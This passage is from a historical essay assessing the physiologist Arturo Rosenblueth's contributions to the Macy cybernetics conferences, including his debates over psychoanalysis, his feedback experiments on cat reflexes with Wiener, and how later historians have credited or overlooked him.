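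Rosenblueth's claim has two parts, and the one about method is more convincing. Psychiatrists depend on what patients tell them, as does a physiologist who tests someone's eyesight by asking which letters they can see. Such reports can be evidence like any other if someone checks them against other evidence.

The part about language was more of a promise. Rosenblueth could describe purpose tremor in a patient reaching for a glass of water without asking what the glass meant to the patient, because anyone could see what he was reaching for. A psychiatrist treating someone who is afraid to cross a bridge has to say whether the fear comes from the height, the crowd or something that once happened there, and physiology in 1951 had no terms for such differences.

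Some of Rosenblueth's colleagues had already tried the translation. According to Σαρλά, Wiener suggested in the 1949 discussion that the body has two kinds of communication. Nerves carry one kind. The other consists of messages addressed "to whom it may concern", which travel in the body's fluids and are closely connected with emotion. Wiener thought that learning might depend on these messages. McCulloch wanted to replace Kubie's "psychic energy" with something that could be counted, the number of relays, or switching elements, that a process ties up in the nervous system.

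Kubie objected that his colleagues were treating neurotic people as if they were all in emotional turmoil, when some of them show no trace of emotion. The objection was a good one, and it also applies to Rosenblueth's programme. Translating a psychiatric condition into physiology may produce a measurable quantity that describes a different condition from the one the psychiatrist started with.

Kubie moved some way towards the others. In 1952 he compared emotions to an engine's governor, which regulates its speed, because emotions both result from mental processes and act back on them. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, he now played down psychoanalytic theory and presented himself as a kind of naturalist observing emotions. The Society sees this as a defensive reaction to years of criticism, which seems right. His change of vocabulary is therefore poor evidence for Rosenblueth's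 claim. To support it, the new language would have had to solve a psychiatric problem that the old one could not.

In 1953, in remarks to the tenth conference summing up the previous nine, McCulloch put the critics' case differently. He conceded "a certain irreverence" towards the unconscious, but complained that nobody could disprove psychodynamic hypotheses, which explain behaviour by hidden mental forces. This objection is stronger than Rosenblueth's and hard to reconcile with it. If an unconscious mental event were nonsense, there would be no hypothesis to test, but McCulloch accepted that the hypotheses meant something and wanted to know what could count against them.

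Kubie's 1949 paper illustrates McCulloch's complaint. By its reasoning, if a well-adjusted woman breaks down at fifty, this confirms that neurotic forces were at work all along, but they may have been at work even if she stays well until she dies. Some claims about unconscious influence can fail, however, such as the prediction that a hypnotised man will leave his chair when the clock strikes. McCulloch's complaint therefore counts against explanations that would fit any outcome, but it doesn't show that unconscious influences are unreal.

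McCulloch's own hostility to psychoanalysis went beyond "irreverence". At the Hixon Symposium, a 1948 meeting on brain and behaviour, he said he did not believe psychoanalysis could cure people, however far its theory developed. His 1953 lecture "The Past of a Delusion", whose title mocks Freud's *The Future of an Illusion*, ended his relations with Kubie. Rosenblueth was probably not at Princeton for McCulloch's summing-up, so it is not a record of Rosenblueth's views, and there is no sign that he ever adopted the argument about disproof.

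### Machines, neurons and the other three meetings

One remark by Rosenblueth about machines is on record, also from March 1951. The psychologist Alex Bavelas had given groups a problem to solve while controlling who could communicate with whom. Groups in which everybody reported to one central person were the fastest, but their members were unhappy, and some of the people passing information to the centre sabotaged the work.

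The participants then discussed whether computers would do better. Σαρλά cites Rosenblueth and Bigelow for the conclusion that machines given only the same instructions as the people would do no better. Bigelow added that a human being does not work like a computing machine, or at least not a typical one. Rosenblueth's remark fits his method of judging people and machines by the same outward tests, and it shows little excitement about computers. The sabotage complicates the comparison, though, because a machine would have had no reason to resent its place in the group.

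The American Society for Cybernetics reports nothing that Rosenblueth said at the 1949, 1950 and 1952 meetings, whether about neurons, machines or the dispute over analogue and digital models of the brain. The 1949 meeting opened with a subject relevant to his field, physiology. Von Neumann had sent a message saying he had calculated that the brain has too few neurons to account for human abilities, and that he suspected some of the work goes on in the chemistry of the individual cell. The Society writes that the physiologists present liked the idea, but does not name them. Pitts then showed that the calculation was wrong.

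In 1950 Gerard argued that the brain works more by continuously varying quantities, as an analogue device does, than by separate on-or-off signals. Two years later he spoke on how nerve cells excite and inhibit one another, and Pitts spoke on transmission at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. This was Rosenblueth's field. Wiener's 1949 suggestion about chemical messages was even closer to Rosenblueth's work with Cannon, but Σαρλά quotes only Wiener, Bateson, McCulloch and Kubie from that discussion.

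Following Heims, Σαρλά lists Rosenblueth with von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch and Pitts as people who thought of brain activity as a code for experience. This is the closest anyone comes to attributing a position on the brain to him at the conferences. A code need not resemble what it stands for, as the dots and dashes of Morse do not resemble letters. Köhler held instead that brain activity and experience have the same structure, so that when a person sees things arranged in space, the underlying brain processes have a matching order. The list includes no dated remark by Rosenblueth, so it shows which side Heims put him on but little about what he said. His comparison of mental events to nerve impulses concerned whether an event happens. Although the comparison sounds digital, Gerard and the others were disputing a different question.

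His silence in those three years may only reflect what the historians chose to report. Heims concentrated on the social scientists, and Dupuy, as the American Society for Cybernetics notes, treated cybernetics as the forerunner of artificial intelligence and cognitive science. Heims had good reason to include a physiologist telling a psychoanalyst that the unconscious is nonsense, but he could easily have left out a technical comment about synapses.

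## How colleagues and historians describe his role

Wiener opens the introduction to *Cybernetics* by calling the book the outcome of more than ten years of joint work with Rosenblueth. No other colleague gave Rosenblueth as much credit in print. But Wiener credits him mostly with a way of working, and is more reserved about his part in the central idea of feedback.

The way of working came from the monthly meetings Rosenblueth led at Harvard. A group of mostly young scientists had dinner at a round table in the medical school's Vanderbilt Hall. One of them, or a guest, then read a paper, and the others gave criticism that Wiener describes as "good-natured but unsparing". Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a Mexican physicist at Wiener's university, used to bring colleagues, and Wiener met Rosenblueth at one of these evenings.

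Rosenblueth and Wiener came to believe that the best opportunities in science lay between the established fields. Rosenblueth insisted that only a team could explore these areas, and that each specialist in it had to know the neighbouring fields well. Mathematicians did not have to be able to run physiological experiments, but they had to be able to criticise and suggest them. Physiologists had to understand what theorems meant for physiology, even if they could not prove them, and tell mathematicians what to look for. Wiener wrote that if a physiological problem is really mathematical, ten physiologists who know no mathematics will get no further than one.

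Wiener writes that "Mr. Bigelow and I" reached the central conclusion about feedback, and he credits Rosenblueth with the answer about tremor and with spreading the ideas. Wiener was not a neutral witness, because he had an interest in his own priority. But he was writing only about five years after the events, in a book he dedicated to Rosenblueth, and had good reason to be generous. The book was the natural place to mention it if Rosenblueth had proposed the idea first.

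Wiener traces the nucleus of the Macy group to a gathering of engineers, physiologists and mathematicians that he and von Neumann held at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44. Rosenblueth missed it because he had just accepted his post in Mexico. McCulloch, who attended both the Princeton meeting and the 1942 one, traces the series to 1942. Each man starts the story at a meeting he attended, as Wiener was not at the 1942 meeting. The choice of starting point makes a large difference to Rosenblueth's place in the story, because he was central to the 1942 meeting.

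### McCulloch and the experiments in Mexico City

In *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, McCulloch told the members in 1953 that the meetings began chiefly because of "Norbert Wiener and his friends in mathematics, communication engineering, and physiology". They had shown that negative feedback applied to problems of regulation and goal-seeking, from steam engines to societies. Rosenblueth is clearly the friend in physiology, but McCulloch names him only later, twice, both times for experiments with Wiener and Pitts.

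Wiener describes the first of these experiments, in which he and Rosenblueth set out in the summer of 1946 to study a feedback problem directly in an animal. They detached a thigh muscle in a cat, fixed it to a lever under known tension, and recorded its contractions and electrical activity. Under a heavy enough load, a single tap set the muscle contracting over and over. Physiologists call this clonus, and Rosenblueth and Wiener suspected it was the same failure as a ship's rudder swinging from side to side.

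The loop in this case runs along a nerve to the muscle, from sense organs in the muscle back along another nerve to the spinal cord, and out again. Rosenblueth and Wiener measured how single impulses passed through each part. Using the method engineers used to calculate how fast a failing control system would oscillate, they calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions a second. They observed rates from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17.

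Wiener called this agreement excellent. It is encouraging because they calculated the figure from the parts of the loop rather than fitting it to the oscillation. But it is a single figure compared with observed rates that varied more than fourfold, and a rather different theory might also have predicted a rate between 12 and 17. A second result supports the feedback explanation more directly. Changing the load altered the rate much less than they had expected, so the rate seemed to depend mainly on the nerve and muscle circuit, not on the weight the muscle was moving.

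The engineers' method assumes a linear system, one in which doubling the input doubles the output. The cat's reflex was not linear, but Rosenblueth and Wiener found that it came much closer when they used the logarithm of the number of nerve impulses per second. One nerve pathway seemed to weaken another by multiplying its effect by a fraction, or by zero when inhibition was complete, rather than by subtracting a fixed amount. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which a linear method can handle.

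Wiener admitted that they had worked too quickly and that repeating the experiments might prove them wrong. By 1953 McCulloch considered the quantitative analysis of clonus "elegant", but he reported that the nervous system's control loops were in general extremely nonlinear and could not be treated with any simple mathematics. He also reported the three men's finding that the nerve cells relaying the reflex in the spinal cord fell into two large groups and one smaller one, according to how much stimulation they needed to fire.

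These experiments are the best evidence that Rosenblueth contributed more to the conferences than a talk and objections. In 1943 he and his co-authors could only point to a resemblance between a patient's tremor and the behavior of a badly adjusted machine, but three years later he and Wiener had measurements from a living reflex, and the group heard about them.

Wiener also writes that "Dr. Rosenblueth and myself" presented the results at the Macy meeting in the autumn of 1946. This was the second conference, and the rosters do not establish whether Rosenblueth attended. Wiener wrote this within about a year, so Rosenblueth was probably there, which raises the number of conferences with good evidence that he attended from two to three. Some doubt remains, because Wiener could have presented joint results alone. He says the two men also presented them at the New York Academy of Sciences at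 the same time, but the American Society for Cybernetics names only Wiener among the featured speakers there.

### Heims and Dupuy

Neither of the two main historians of the conferences puts Rosenblueth at the centre, largely because of the subjects of their books. Heims wrote a joint biography of von Neumann and Wiener before turning to the social scientists. He explains in *The Cybernetics Group* that he came to treat conversation among researchers as the organising principle, and studied how elite groups within a field decide what counts as good work and who gets funding. This approach favours people who kept speaking at the meetings and could influence a discipline in the United States. Rosenblueth lived abroad and belonged to a field that Heims had set aside.

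The publisher's description of *The Cybernetics Group* lists ten "luminaries" of the conferences and omits Rosenblueth. The list shows whom the publisher expected readers in 1991 to recognise or care about, but it is a poor guide to who contributed most. It includes Kurt Lewin, a social psychologist who died before the third conference, and Northrop, who was mostly silent. Heims himself seems to have placed Rosenblueth higher. According to Guzik Glantz, Heims counted him in a "cybernetic family" with Wiener, McCulloch, von Neumann and Pitts. The five kept in touch through letters and visits as well as at the meetings.

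Dupuy (2000) looks for the origins of cognitive science in *The Mechanization of the Mind*. The publisher's blurb names von Neumann, Wiener, McCulloch and Pitts as the great minds who gathered in March 1946. In the first three chapters, which include the one on the Macy conferences, Dupuy names sections after McCulloch's neurons and von Neumann's machine but none after Rosenblueth or Wiener, so the omission does not single Rosenblueth out.

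McCulloch and Pitts, who described networks of nerve cells as carrying out logic, are the natural starting point for tracing the ancestry of cognitive science. Rosenblueth deliberately left the inside of the organism out of his account of purpose, so he offered no theory of how a mind computes. He appears in this history mainly as a co-author. The article *Modeling Cognition*, which builds on Dupuy, lists the feedback model of Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow alongside the Turing machine, an abstract model of computation, among the models from which cognitive science grew.

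### Did the Harvard club become the Macy group?

Guzik Glantz gives Rosenblueth a much larger part. In *Analogías entre hombre y máquina* (2014), she argues that the central ideas of cybernetics matured in his Harvard meetings, which she calls the Philosophy of Science Club. In her biographical article, *Entre la experimentación y los modelos abstractos*, she goes further and says that the club later moved its discussions to New York, where its members took the name "Cybernetics Group".

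Her best evidence is the list of people who came. Besides Rosenblueth's laboratory colleagues, she names Fremont-Smith and McCulloch, who joined later. If she is right, the men who ran and chaired the Macy conferences had both attended Rosenblueth's evening meetings. She also names Robert S. Morison, apparently the Robert Morison who headed medical sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation when Wiener and Rosenblueth applied there for money. The club gave Rosenblueth connections that lasted long after he left Boston.

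The claim that the Harvard club turned into the Macy conferences is harder to accept. Wiener says the Harvard meetings ended in 1944, when Rosenblueth went to Mexico. Of the people Guzik Glantz names at the club, only Rosenblueth, Wiener, McCulloch and Fremont-Smith were in the conferences' core group of 21 two years later. The unsparing style of discussion could have come from Harvard, but Wiener describes the Macy format as traditional to the Foundation and credits Fremont-Smith with developing it. Several founders met at the club and learned to argue across disciplines there, but it was not an early version of the conferences.

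Guzik Glantz also explains that Rosenblueth spoke in 1942 because Cannon, whom the Foundation had invited, could not attend and recommended him instead. In her account, Rosenblueth's talk aroused so much interest that those present decided to hold a series of conferences on feedback and circular causality, concepts she attributes to him. Randall Whitaker agrees about the talk's effect in a 2003 essay for the American Society for Cybernetics, writing of those who pressed for the series that "it was Rosenblueth who had excited these people."

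### Whose idea was it?

Guzik Glantz and Wiener disagree about who first had the idea that Rosenblueth presented. According to Guzik Glantz, Wiener and Bigelow brought Rosenblueth into their work because he and Cannon were already concerned with feedback and with circular causes linking brain and body. Wiener says that he and Bigelow consulted Rosenblueth only after reaching their conclusion.

Her version is plausible, because Cannon's homeostasis is a theory of self-correction and Rosenblueth had worked with him for a decade. But keeping blood sugar steady is a different problem from controlling a voluntary movement, such as reaching for a pencil. To show that Rosenblueth had the idea first, a historian would need a letter or lecture, dated before the gunnery work, in which he explained voluntary movement by feedback.

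Wiener's opening sentence dates his work with Rosenblueth to ten years before 1948, which was before the war. He adds that they had agreed on how to work long before they chose a subject, and that the war decided the subject. By his account, Guzik Glantz is right that the method came from Harvard, but the feedback theory of purpose came from work on anti-aircraft gunnery.

Work on feedback predates Rosenblueth and his colleagues. Wiener cites an 1868 paper on governors by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, and McCulloch credits the Russian physiologist Ivan Sechenov with finding a stabilising system in the nervous system in 1865. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, notes that the field had numerous antecedents, although writers often date it to 1943. The new claim in 1943 was that one analysis of purpose covered machines, animals and people. Pickering associates that claim with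 Rosenblueth's thinking.

Pickering cites a 2022 article on Mexican intellectual networks by Andrés Burbano and Everardo Reyes, who treat Rosenblueth as a key figure in the founding of cybernetics. They argue that personal affinities matter as much as shared scientific goals in keeping a field together. Rosenblueth's long friendship with Wiener fits this argument well. Part of their evidence comes from 2018 interviews with researchers, several of them from institutions where Rosenblueth had worked. These interviews can show his legacy in Mexico, but they can't establish who proposed which ideas in Boston almost eighty years earlier.

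Rosenblueth therefore did more than transmit the theory, but "originator" overstates his role, since the first step, from aiming guns to moving the hand, seems to have been Wiener and Bigelow's. He identified the disease that made the theory more than an analogy, helped turn it into a general account of behaviour, presented it to the people who organized the conferences, and then tested part of it on animals.

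### Nationality and the histories

Chaar López (2022), in *Latina/o/e technoscience*, explains Rosenblueth's modest place in the histories differently, arguing that they have often sidelined non-white actors and women. He discusses Rosenblueth's part in cybernetics alongside that of Mexican women who assembled semiconductors, and treats both as work that earlier accounts overlooked.

The comparison is much stronger for the assembly workers than for Rosenblueth. Wiener dedicated the best-known book in the field to him, and he ran a laboratory and belonged to El Colegio Nacional, one of Mexico's most prestigious cultural institutions. The histories also give little space to Bigelow, an American who co-wrote the same paper. Heims and Dupuy chose subjects that left little room for either man, which explains much of the neglect without reference to race.

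Rosenblueth's nationality did, however, affect what historians had to record. Iglesias Granda and Sánchez Cuervo write in *José Gaos, Eduardo Nicol, and the criticism of cybernetics in Mexico* that he left the United States because he could not get a permanent post without becoming an American citizen. Had he been a citizen, he might have stayed in Boston and attended every meeting.

Money may also have kept Rosenblueth away from the conferences. Wiener describes a five-year plan in which he and Rosenblueth would take turns spending six months at each other's institutions. But Guzik Glantz, using the Rockefeller Foundation's archives, reports that the Foundation wanted Rosenblueth to stay in Mexico and paid only for Wiener's travel. Iglesias Granda and Sánchez Cuervo say the funding allowed Rosenblueth to travel as well. Guzik Glantz's account is better supported, since the Foundation's own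 papers should show whose fares it meant to pay. Wiener and Rosenblueth had used about $10,000 of the available $27,000 when the project ended in 1952.

Some accounts of American cybernetics omit Rosenblueth because he was neither a social scientist nor a theorist of computation, and recent work on Latin America does not always include him either. José-Carlos Mariátegui's *Hidden Histories of Technology and Cybernetics in Latin America* (2026) covers computing in Argentina, computer art in Brazil and government information systems in Peru and Uruguay, but does not mention him. It focuses on projects that applied cybernetics to local social problems, mostly from the 1960s onwards. Rosenblueth, a physiologist who studied reflexes in the laboratory in the 1940s, falls outside that scope.

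### "An influential member of the core group"

People who describe Rosenblueth briefly tend to call him an influential member of the core group. He was certainly a member, but whether he was influential depends a good deal on which years one considers.

Whitaker argues that the ten conferences added little to the ideas of 1942 except the name "cybernetics" and some information theory, the mathematics of messages. If he is right, Rosenblueth had presented most of the content before the series began. But information theory was a major addition. McCulloch recalled that the members eventually grew so tired of far-fetched applications of feedback that they agreed not to discuss the subject for the rest of one conference. They had also realised that the information carried by a feedback loop mattered, rather than the energy. They then moved on to computers, memory and language, and McCulloch's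 long review of those topics doesn't mention Rosenblueth.

His only recorded contributions to the later meetings are his objections of March 1951. There is little sign that they changed anyone's mind, since Kubie later changed his language after years of criticism from others. The transactions are a biased measure of influence, though. McCulloch admitted that as chairman he deliberately gave the floor to whoever disagreed, and that those who understood and agreed left "nary a trace". The transactions would not show whether a member had quietly persuaded others or had agreed with a paper on synapses without speaking.

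Much of Rosenblueth's influence also came from outside the conferences. According to the University of Illinois Archives, the conferences were rare occasions for these scholars to meet, and they used various other means to build a community. For Rosenblueth, those means included his laboratory. Wiener wrote much of *Cybernetics* in Mexico, Pitts collaborated on the reflex experiments, and Heinz von Foerster, who edited the transactions, later spent a sabbatical year working with Rosenblueth and McCulloch. None of this required Rosenblueth to be in New York or appears in a list of conference speakers.
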